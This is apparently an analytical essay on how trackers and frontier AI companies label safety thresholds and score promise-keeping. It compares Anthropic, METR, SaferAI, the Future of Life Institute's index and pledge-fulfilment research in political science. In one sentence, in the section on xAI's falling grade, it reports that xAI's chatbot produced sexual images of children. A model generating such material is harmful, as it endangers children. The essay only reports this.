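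How to weigh these results depends on what CB-2 measures. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, described Anthropic's assessment as a test of whether a model can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". The results for Mythos 5.2 are fairly reassuring about substitution but much less so about acceleration, since 15 working days is around 120 hours and the participants' figure was 16 hours.

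The model may also be more capable than the exercise showed. Teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model, so better tools might have led to better reports.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Without a number fixed in advance, readers can see only that the scores went up and that Anthropic decided they hadn't gone up enough. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

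MCNAIR raised the related problem that Anthropic relies heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 card in May. Exercises with experts are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and small, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

The text for Mythos 5.2 heavily qualifies the label, which ultimately depends on Anthropic's judgement. That judgement looks reasonable, but another company could have published the same results under the label "cannot rule out".

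### Gemini 3.1 Pro: an alert below the critical level

Google labeled Gemini 3.1 Pro as having reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level, and kept its mitigations active, according to ConductAtlas's record of the model card. Google has released newer models since.

The reasoning in that record is that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor. This comparison supports the idea of an alert, but it provides little evidence of how far the model was from the critical level, because a model can be close to that level or well short of it after an improvement of any size.

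The two-part label is still better than a plain "not reached" because it includes its own qualification. A journalist could lose the warning only by leaving out the first half of Google's sentence.

In its framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. That is a sensible use for rough estimates, but because they are so uncertain, even a precise test score would leave a good deal to judgement.

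### The threshold for accelerating AI research

Outside reviewers have commented most on Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research in any key field. METR, which reviewed that part of the report with some access to private material, agreed with the rating but not with Anthropic's argument for it.

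In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the rating because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

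The label was accurate but inadequately supported, a problem that is easy to miss if one checks only whether the label turned out to be right. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published a second review covering the expected changes. In that review, METR noted that the report still relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

By August, Anthropic's rating had risen to "low". The ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic expressed less confidence in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model now meets it if overall progress in AI capabilities is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. A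 speedup due only to more computing power would not count.

The public and private versions of the August report differed on how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

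The estimate of 1.97 was far too uncertain for the difference from 2 to mean anything, yet Anthropic publicly gave readers a firm answer despite its own doubts. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly supports the label but doesn't justify leaving out the doubt.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a model can cross without posing much immediate danger.

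On the same day, November 5, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The label "not reached" is clearly right at the bottom of that range and clearly wrong at the top.

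Readers can do little to narrow the range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

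Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's biological label for Mythos 5.2 but objected to its decision, made days after METR's study came out, that the model did not trigger the AI research threshold.

By then, Anthropic had been more cautious in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use these filings to warn investors about risks, so the wording may lean towards caution. It is still closer to METR's estimate than "not yet by a factor of 2" was, and much like the "cannot rule out" that OpenAI had used for Astra in August.

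## What does "partial" mean, and do coders agree on it?

A capability threshold is either crossed or not, and much of the argument over Anthropic's AI research threshold arose because the company had to decide which. Trackers of broader promises usually allow a third answer, "partial". The word can mean that a company did some of the things it promised, that it did one of them to a degree, or that it has started but not finished. Unless coders settle on one meaning, they can read the same documents, agree on the facts and still choose different labels.

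### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, built the Seoul Commitment Tracker to cover the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The nonprofit's executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced it on the forum LessWrong in February 2025, on the day the frameworks were due. The tracker lists verdicts on whether companies kept the promise and, separately, letter grades.

The Seoul promise splits fairly easily into components, such as risk thresholds, a plan for a model that reaches one, and a commitment to stop in the extreme case. The Midas Project (2025) said that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Meta had published a framework around the time of the deadline, so publishing one was evidently not enough.

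The word "publicly" matters because a company may have private thresholds that outsiders cannot check. But the signatories had promised to publish their frameworks, so a company that kept its whole policy private still broke that promise.

According to ITU's description of the tracker's results, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. The Midas Project's figure of ten combines the four that partly complied with the six that fell short. The share of companies that broke their promise is 63% if "partial" counts as failure and 38% if it counts as compliance. Giving the four partial companies half credit produces a compliance rate of 50%.

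The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The verdict records whether a company published what it had promised to publish. The grade is an opinion of how good the policy is as written and, where there is evidence, how well the company has carried it out, so a company could do everything it promised and still get a B- at best.

Companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds, but the text does not specify how precise these must be, so a vague threshold can satisfy the component and still lower the grade. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The F grades probably went to the six companies that fell short, since a grader has nothing to credit when a company has no policy. If so, an F mostly means that a policy is missing, and the other grades reflect the quality of an existing policy.

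Letter grades can also make promise-keeping look more complete than it is. Evaluators in South Korea gave Dongjak, a district of Seoul, their top grade for keeping election pledges when it had completed 75 out of 107, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dongjak District Achieves Top Grade for Three Consecutive Years*. Completion was only one of five criteria, which also included communication with residents, and the district's completion rate was well above the national average of 53%. Both this grade and the B- with no component missing are defensible, but a reader who takes a letter as the share of promises kept will misread them.

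Johnston rightly told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take". Johnston still found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were.

Johnston also doubted whether some published policies fulfilled the promise at all. Meta offered certain security protections only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston found no such exceptions in the Seoul commitments and thought companies should label conditional plans as intentions.

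A three-level scale fits these clauses badly. "Partial" seems harsh because the component is present in full, but the company has also described circumstances in which it might not act. "Met, with a condition" would be more accurate, as long as the coder quotes the condition.

METR found that twelve companies had frameworks in December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The tracker's full and partial verdicts in February also totaled ten. If "fallen short" meant having no framework, the number of original signatories with one did not change in those ten months.

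A total can obscure ambiguous cases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight evidently include IBM and Samsung, which METR found hard to classify. Treating those two as failures raises the failure rate from 30% to 40%.

### Five ways to combine the parts of a promise

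Suppose a company made a promise with five components. It met three by setting risk thresholds, testing its models against them and describing its safeguards. The fourth was an outside review of its two models, but the reviewers examined only one. The company never wrote the fifth, a policy for halting deployment.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every component required | 3 of 5 fully met | Not met |
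| Any progress counts | 4 of 5 at least half met | Met |
| Majority of components | 3 of 5 is more than half | Met |
| Average, equal weights | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 5 | 70% |
| Weakest component | Lowest score is the halting policy | 0% |

On a three-level scale, the company would be "partial", a label that covers nearly the whole range between failure and success. The same label would apply to a company that had half met one component and ignored the other four, which would average 10%, and to one that had fully met four components and half met the fifth, which would average 90%.

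Requiring every component is closest to the ordinary meaning of keeping a promise, and The Midas Project used this rule for its headline. The rule treats a small omission like a large one, so it works best with a list of what was missing. Counting any progress is too lenient, because a company can earn the label with a single meeting or draft.

A majority rule is hard to defend for safety promises because it ignores which components are missing. The company above passes without a halting policy, and it would also pass if it had that policy but had never tested its models.

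Averages keep more of the detail, but the coder has to choose the weights. If the halting policy counts three times as much as each of the others, the company scores 3.5 out of 7, or 50%. A coder can also change the weights without meaning to. Splitting the testing component into three separate tests, all of them done, gives 5.5 out of 7, or 79%, without any change in what the company does.

Scoring by the average or by the weakest component also affects how much a company's next piece of work raises its score. Suppose the company has time either to finish the outside review or to write half of the halting policy. Either would raise the average to 80%. Under the weakest-component rule, finishing the review would leave the score at zero, while writing half of the policy would raise it to 50%.

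The weakest-component rule suits promises whose parts depend on one another. Thresholds do little good if a company has no plan for a model that crosses them, so the rule is a reasonable candidate for the core of the Seoul promise. The rule would suit the White House commitments poorly, because failing to label AI-generated images does not undo good work on protecting model weights. An average works better for such a list, provided the individual scores appear beside it.

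### What pledge researchers do with the middle category

Political scientists have been checking whether parties keep their election promises since at least the 1960s. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), the largest cross-country comparison listed here, examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. It found that most parties that enter government keep a large share of their pledges, contrary to the popular view.

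Researchers who study political pledges usually sort them into fully fulfilled, partially fulfilled and unfulfilled. A pledge counts as partially fulfilled if the government acted in the promised direction but stopped short. If a party promised 10,000 new police officers and hired 6,000, most coders would call that partial. They might disagree if it hired only 300, because a definition that requires "some action" doesn't say how much is enough.

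Many published figures combine partial and full implementation. In Austria, for example, governing parties at least partially implemented 51% of their testable social policy promises between 1990 and 2013. Based on that figure alone, the share they fully implemented could be anything from zero to 51%.

This matters less when the gap between parties is large. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* contrasts the British Conservatives, who kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, with Austria's FPÖ, which had enacted 24% of its commitments by the end of its term in 2002. If the Austrian figure leaves out partly kept pledges, about 87% of the FPÖ's remaining pledges would have to be partly kept for the party to reach 90% by counting them as kept. If two parties were at 55% and 60%, a few partly kept pledges could reverse their order.

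Coders can disagree before they rate any pledge, because they must first decide what counts as one. In a doctoral thesis, Mueller compared the decisions of nine pledge experts in a reliability exercise with those of crowd workers who had received instructions. Mueller expected disagreement within and between the groups. The exercise was about identifying pledges, so it doesn't measure how often experts agree on "partial", but two people who understand a promise differently are unlikely to agree on how much of it someone kept.

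A stricter definition helps only partly. Many researchers count a statement as a pledge only if it clearly commits to something they can later verify. *Narrow but underdetermined* uses examples from real coding to argue that this definition still leaves room for interpretation, because the words of a sentence rarely settle everything it might mean. The same problem affects AI commitments. For example, a promise to test a model "before release" doesn't specify whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release.

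### How merging can make coders look more reliable

An invented example shows how a study can report good agreement even if its coders often disagree about the middle category. Two coders independently rate the same 100 promises:

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: partial | Coder B: broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: kept | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Coder A: partial | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Coder A: broken | 0 | 5 | 20 |

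The coders agreed on 76 promises and disagreed on 24. In every disagreement, one coder chose "partial". At least one coder used that label for 40 promises, but both used it for only 16.

Merging "partial" with "kept", so that the only labels are "at least partly kept" and "broken", raises agreement between the coders to 90%. Merging it with "broken" instead, so that the labels are "kept" and "not fully kept", raises agreement to 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, also rises, from 0.62 to 0.73 with the first merger and 0.72 with the second. Agreement rises because each merger removes one of the two boundaries the coders disagreed about.

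Whether a study counts "partial" as kept changes the headline result much more than it changes the agreement rate. Each coder would report that 75% of promises were at least partly kept, or that 47% were kept in full. Counting "partial" as kept gives a study both its highest agreement rate and its most flattering result. Researchers should publish the agreement rate for all three labels, and preferably the full table.

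In Anthropic's archived roadmap goals, the "partial" label often depended on how strictly the text was read. Of the five components labeled "partial" on a strict reading, only one stayed "partial" on a lenient reading, while three became "met" and one was no longer due. The two readings gave the same label to 11 of the 19 components (58%). This comparison applied two reading rules to the same text and did not test agreement between independent coders.

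The public may draw the line in yet another place. A 2016 manuscript by Thomson and colleagues cites an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. Mueller argues that the gap between public and scholarly views comes partly from different understandings of pledges and partly from where voters get their information. If voters think of a half-kept promise as a broken one, "at least partially fulfilled" will seem generous to them. Readers of AI trackers could easily react the same way.

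### Summit promises on a scale from −1 to +1

Researchers at the University of Toronto score how well G7 and G20 members keep the voluntary promises they make at summits. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. The researchers average the scores and often convert the average to a percentage by adding one, dividing by two and multiplying by 100.

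The middle score therefore has two meanings. A government that has done half the work and stopped can receive the same 0 as one that has started a programme and is on course to complete it. The conversion also gives partial compliance exactly half credit, a value that was chosen rather than measured.

An average doesn't show whether a government partly kept many promises or fully kept most and ignored the rest. If one government fully keeps four of its ten promises and partly keeps six, and another fully keeps seven of ten and ignores three, both average 0.4, or 70%. Counting "partial" as kept would raise the first government to 100%, and counting it as broken would lower it to 40%. The second would stay at 70% either way.

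The Seoul signatories would average zero on this scale, with six scoring +1, four scoring 0 and six scoring −1. Many readers would probably think a zero meant nobody had done anything, even though it converts to 50%.

The most useful part of the Toronto method, though less visible in the totals, is the separate scoring guidelines the researchers write for each promise. For a promise of both money and new rules, for instance, the guidelines can give +1 only to governments that provide both and 0 to those that provide one. The middle category then has a specific meaning that another coder can apply.

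The researchers also invite comments from outsiders, which can catch missing evidence. But these comments can't be used to calculate an agreement rate, because that requires someone to rate the same government and promise without seeing the first rating. Comments may also push scores upward, since a government has little reason to ask for a lower one.

### Completion ratings in open-government reviews

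The Open Government Partnership asks its members, which include national and city governments, to write action plans with specific promises about transparency and public participation. Its Independent Reporting Mechanism reviews the plans and uses a completion scale with two middle categories instead of one, placing "limited" and "substantial" between "not started" and "complete".

Splitting the middle category into "limited" and "substantial" helps readers tell a serious effort from a token one. The invented company with an average of 70% would probably be "substantial", and the company with 10% would be "limited". But the split also gives coders another boundary to disagree about. Results also depend on how someone later groups the categories, since "substantial or complete" includes only the higher of the two middle categories, while "at least limited" includes both.

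South Korea's action plan for 2016 to 2018 shows why the wording of a promise matters for such ratings. The ten commitments listed in Chung (2020), *South Korea End-of-Term Report 2016–2018*, include removing ActiveX, an old Microsoft browser technology, and encouraging citizens to take part in developing policy. A reviewer could call the ActiveX work half done when half of the government websites that needed it no longer did, but citizen participation has no obvious halfway point. Chung (2018), in *Republic of Korea Mid-Term Report 2016-2018*, had already described the plan as "vaguely formulated" and recommended that the next one clearly define its intended results.

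Both reports name Chung as their researcher. One informed person can rate a whole plan consistently, and a reader can check the ratings against the discussion of each commitment. But a single set of ratings can't produce an agreement rate, even if editors or experts review it before publication. The explanation beside each label therefore matters more for persuading readers, both for open-government ratings like these and for the Toronto scores.

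Every action in a promise may also be completed without achieving the intended result. In Open Government Partnership's *Provide More Transparent Meeting Information and Minutes*, the Seoul city government planned disclosure guidelines, staff training and promotion to get departments to disclose more of their meetings and, eventually, to involve more citizens. The city could write every guideline and train every official without changing how much its departments disclosed. A coder who rated the actions would then choose "complete", while one who rated the results might choose "limited".

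The Open Government Partnership now rates early results separately from completion. In its *IRM Results Report* (2024) on South Korea's plan two cycles later, reviewers found moderate early results for four of 14 commitments. Those four count as successes if the threshold is "moderate" but not if it is higher. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the completion ratings, which record what the government did.

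### Which lessons carry over to AI companies

The Toronto practice of defining the middle category separately for each promise would work for AI companies with little change. For the Seoul commitments, a tracker could count a framework with thresholds for some severe risks but not others as "partial", and a one-line statement of concern as "unmet". It would need to publish those definitions before assessing the companies, so that nobody could suspect it of changing them to favour a particular company.

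Pledge researchers also usefully separate promises to change something from promises to carry on as before. Thomson and colleagues analysed the second kind separately because they expected governments to keep most of them. For some AI companies, much of the Seoul promise was also to continue what they were already doing. According to METR, companies had begun publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the summit. If a company already had a framework, a "fulfilled" label is weaker evidence of the summit's effect than it is for a company that had none.

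Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that political parties expecting obstacles may make more modest pledges, which would make fulfilment rates hard to compare. This problem applies even more strongly to AI companies, which often write their own commitments and have time to find out what they can easily do. A company with a perfect record may have been diligent or may have promised very little, so a tracker should show how demanding each promise was.

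Vagueness is harder to deal with. Pledge researchers can leave out statements that are too vague to test and still have thousands of pledges to study. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found "vague commitments", so an AI tracker that left them out might discard much of what it was created to follow. Trackers should probably keep such promises on the page and mark them "untestable". If they use "partial" instead, readers will think someone found evidence of half-finished work.

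There is also much less public evidence about AI companies' commitments than about election pledges. Someone checking a pledge can often look up a law or a budget, but coders checking an AI company may have only the company's own written account. If two coders both believe that account, a high agreement rate shows that they read it the same way, but both would be wrong if the company had left out a failed test. Trackers therefore need to record the source of each label as well as the agreement between coders, and distinguish "the company reports that it did this" from "an outsider confirmed it".

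Labeling errors also matter more when there are few cases. One wrong label among more than 20,000 pledges barely changes the total, but moving one of sixteen companies from "partial" to "fulfilled" changes the share of full compliance by more than six percentage points. A tracker this small should name and explain each borderline case, since the errors won't average out.

Elections also set a date after which "in progress" is no longer a reasonable answer. Many AI commitments have no such date, and a company that is "working on" an undated promise can stay in the middle category indefinitely. A pledge's status halfway through a term can also be informative. In Quebec between 1994 and 2014, a government that had not enacted a pledge in the first half of its term was much less likely ever to fulfil it.

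Some newer promises do have dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A tracker could write its rules for scoring the auditor promise now. It might give full credit to a company that names its auditor and confirms that work has begun, partial credit to one that announces a contract without naming the auditor, and none to one that is still looking. It would also have to decide how to score a company that hires its auditor a few days late, preferably before anyone knows which companies missed the deadline.

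## Why can one company be "fulfilled" on one tracker and "weak" on another?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies that had "fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks" after the Seoul summit. Cohere was one of them, and its framework scored 8%. The two results are consistent because Cohere had promised to publish a framework and it published a thin one.

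Most disagreements between trackers are only apparent. They arise because researchers ask different questions, read documents from different dates, treat missing information differently, or set different thresholds for each grade.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They based their 65 criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Within each dimension, some criteria count for more than others.

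Each criterion has a checklist. One, for instance, asks whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of damage for cyberattacks. The scorer then chooses from seven marks:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
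| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale, partly so that scorers can distinguish a company that ignores a subject from one that mentions it. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words, covering a little over 100 pages of frameworks. Publishing this material is the best feature of the study, because a reader who disputes a score can find the sentence it depends on.

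Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24% and Meta at 21%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

A company that adopted its peers' best practices could score 51% overall, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling". By category, the ceiling ranges from 75% for governance to 28% for risk analysis. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by borrowing from their peers, but this would help much less with risk analysis, since no company has written down a good way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

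Anthropic's score of 34% means that, on average, its framework falls between "partly" and "moderately" addressing what a mature high-risk industry would cover. The score does not measure how many of its promises Anthropic kept. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They also acknowledge that their method scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it. A company could therefore score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, and a score for the framework cannot reflect that.

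The scoring also involves judgement. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often independent scorers would agree, because the reviewers started from existing scores. Governance may score higher than the other dimensions partly because its first scorer was more generous. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which finished third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check G42's scores against the published quotations.

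### How the Future of Life Institute grades a company

The AI Safety Index covers much more than safety frameworks. For the summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. They sorted this evidence under the 37 indicators on grading sheets and gave the sheets to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

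Each reviewer receives the domains that suit their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, without scoring the individual indicators. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. Information sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as safety frameworks, with four.

The biggest difference from SaferAI's method is that the institute's reviewers weigh the evidence using their own judgment rather than a fixed formula. Nobody outside the panel can trace a C in the Index back to an indicator, the way anyone can trace SaferAI's 34% back to 65 separate marks. Using judgment lets an expert count one egregious failure more heavily than several minor strengths, which a fixed formula would not allow. But two reviewers can also weigh the same evidence in opposite ways without readers finding out.

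The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. A company averages 2.0 if four reviewers all give it a C, or if two give it an A and two give it an F. The published grade is the same, although the reviewers agree that the company is mediocre in the first case and are sharply divided in the second. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain without naming anyone.

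Converting averages to letter grades also hides differences between companies. Each company receives the highest letter whose value its average reaches, with C at 2.0, C+ at 2.3 and B- at 2.7. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore both receive a C, even though OpenAI's grades are one step higher in safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, and the same in the other domains.

OpenAI's letter grades over the past year are a poor guide to its progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave it a C, with a score of 2.10. It rose to a C+ with 2.31 that winter, then returned to a C with 2.28 in summer 2026. Its grade ended the year where it began, but its score had risen clearly and then dropped by only 0.03, which is too little to mean much. The institute's 2026 report also labels the 2.28 inconsistently, as a C+ in the discussion of results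 and a C in the table beneath.

If the institute rounded each average to the nearest letter instead of rounding down, six of the nine letters would change. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still fail. Axios reported that the failing companies included one each from the US, China and Europe, but that result depends on rounding down. Neither rule is wrong, but readers who see xAI's F should know it was 0.05 points from a D-.

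### The Seoul commitments inside the Index

The Index includes the Seoul commitments as one of its ten indicators for information sharing. The institute describes the indicator as measuring adherence to the pledges, but the grading sheet records whether a company signed, whether it published a framework, and how far it has put the framework into practice. The sheet has no entries for separate components such as risk thresholds or a plan to halt development, which The Midas Project considered in its Seoul tracker.

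The sheet gives Anthropic and Meta the highest status, "substantially implemented". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are "in progress". Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed but have not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not signed.

Anthropic and Meta rated their own frameworks "substantially implemented" in the institute's survey, which asked companies to pick the highest of four statuses that accurately described their framework, from not published to fully implemented. Companies that picked "substantially implemented" were supposed to say which parts were missing and when they expected to finish them. Neither company's published answer lists any missing parts. The institute cannot check such answers and acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful".

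OpenAI chose "in progress", a more modest status than Meta's, although reviewers graded OpenAI's framework higher. Both the statuses and the grades may be accurate, since an undemanding policy is easier to finish implementing than an ambitious one. OpenAI may also have judged itself more strictly. A table showing only the statuses would make Meta look further ahead.

The indicator has little direct effect on the overall grade. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this one would raise the domain grade by 0.43 and the overall grade by about 0.07. That overall change is still more than three times the amount by which OpenAI missed a C+.

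The institute reports that the four companies without a safety framework also received a small increase in the safety frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had signed a Chinese set, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Mistral's credit is odder, because it had signed a promise in Seoul to publish a framework and had not published one. A tracker should not reward a company for making a promise it has broken, even though the credit made no visible difference to Mistral's grade for the domain, which was still an F.

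### The same companies side by side

The table compares seven companies. The first set of results comes from The Midas Project's February 2025 announcement, and a dash means the announcement gives no individual verdict or grade. The last three columns come from the summer 2026 Index.

| Company | The Midas Project | Stelling and colleagues | Index: Seoul status | Index: frameworks | Index: overall |
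|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | Substantially implemented | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | – | 33% | In progress | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | – | 20% | In progress | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Unfulfilled | 21% | Substantially implemented | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Unfulfilled | 16% | In progress | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | – | Not scored | Not published | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Mistral | Unfulfilled | Not scored | Not published | F | F (0.33) |

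Meta's ratings vary the most across trackers. A journalist could truthfully write that Meta failed to fulfil the Seoul commitments, that it has substantially implemented its safety framework, that the framework scores 21%, and that the company gets a D+.

The trackers agree more than this suggests when they assess similar things. Stelling and colleagues and the Index both grade the frameworks of the same five companies. In nine of the ten possible pairs, the same company gets the higher grade from both, and the exception is the pair of Meta and Google DeepMind.

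### Different questions and different dates

The ratings in Meta's row differ mostly because the trackers asked different questions. The Midas Project asked whether Meta had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise. The institute's survey asked how much of Meta's own policy the company had carried out, and Stelling and colleagues asked how well that policy compares with risk management in other industries. Meta's overall D+ also covers matters that have little to do with its framework, such as child safety and the treatment of whistleblowers.

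A tracker can change what it measures between editions. In October 2024, SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak", according to TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI was counting all public documents at the time, including system cards and research papers. It later counted only frameworks, partly because the old method favored companies that publish a lot. Under the new method, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind. Meta's policy may have improved, but Google DeepMind had also lost credit for what it publishes outside its framework.

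Stelling and colleagues had a good reason for the restriction, because a promise in a framework is supposed to last. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but an outsider can't tell whether that was a lasting practice or an experiment it has since dropped. However, the restriction also means that a company can do something well, describe it in a research paper, and get no credit for it.

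Ratings also differ partly because the trackers assessed companies at different times. The Midas Project assessed Meta in February 2025, and Meta published a new version of its framework in April 2026, in time for the Index, so "unfulfilled" and "substantially implemented" could both have been correct at the time. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy from May 2025. The institute's reviewers read a substantially different version with the same name from April 2026, after the company had withdrawn its commitment to pause.

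Readers of a table like the one above tend to assume that every entry is current. A tracker can prevent this by printing the document's version and date beside each score, as the institute does on its grading sheets for frameworks. But someone who copies the grade into a news story or another table can easily leave out the date.

### What happens when a company publishes nothing

Stelling and colleagues give 0% for a criterion that a framework doesn't mention. A company with no framework gets no score, so Mistral and Z.ai are missing from the results while Cohere is at the bottom with 8%. SaferAI rated Mistral "very weak" in 2024. Mistral lost that label without publishing a framework, because SaferAI stopped rating companies that didn't have one.

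This also affects the averages, because the median of 18% covers only companies that had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not, and counting each as zero would lower the median to about 14%. Reporting both figures would be reasonable, since the first describes the quality of existing frameworks and the second how the signatories did as a group.

The institute lets its reviewers decide how to treat a company's silence, and they don't all agree. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. An absence of complaints is weak evidence that employees can speak safely, particularly at a company with no known channel for complaints, and it should count for less than a published policy.

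A company can also disclose less from one edition to the next. xAI's average almost halved between summer 2025 and summer 2026, from 1.23 to 0.65, and in 2026 it failed to answer the survey for the first time. The missing survey can't be blamed for the whole fall, because reviewers also criticised xAI for reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children, and the institute had added an indicator on serious incidents. The institute published only domain letter grades and a few comments, so an outsider can't work out how much each of these contributed.

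### The same text, graded 33% and C+

OpenAI had not revised its framework since April 2025, so both groups of graders read the same text. This makes it the clearest case for comparing their grading standards. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 33%, and the institute's panel gave it a C+.

The C+ is much more generous as a number. It is worth at least 2.3 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, or about 53% of the maximum. But the two maximums are different, because SaferAI's 100% means fulfilling every criterion to the highest possible standard, and the best company in each category rarely comes close. The institute also tells its reviewers to grade against absolute standards and not on a curve, but each reviewer uses their own judgement and weights. An expert who thinks of a C as "better than most, still inadequate" could agree with everything in SaferAI's assessment.

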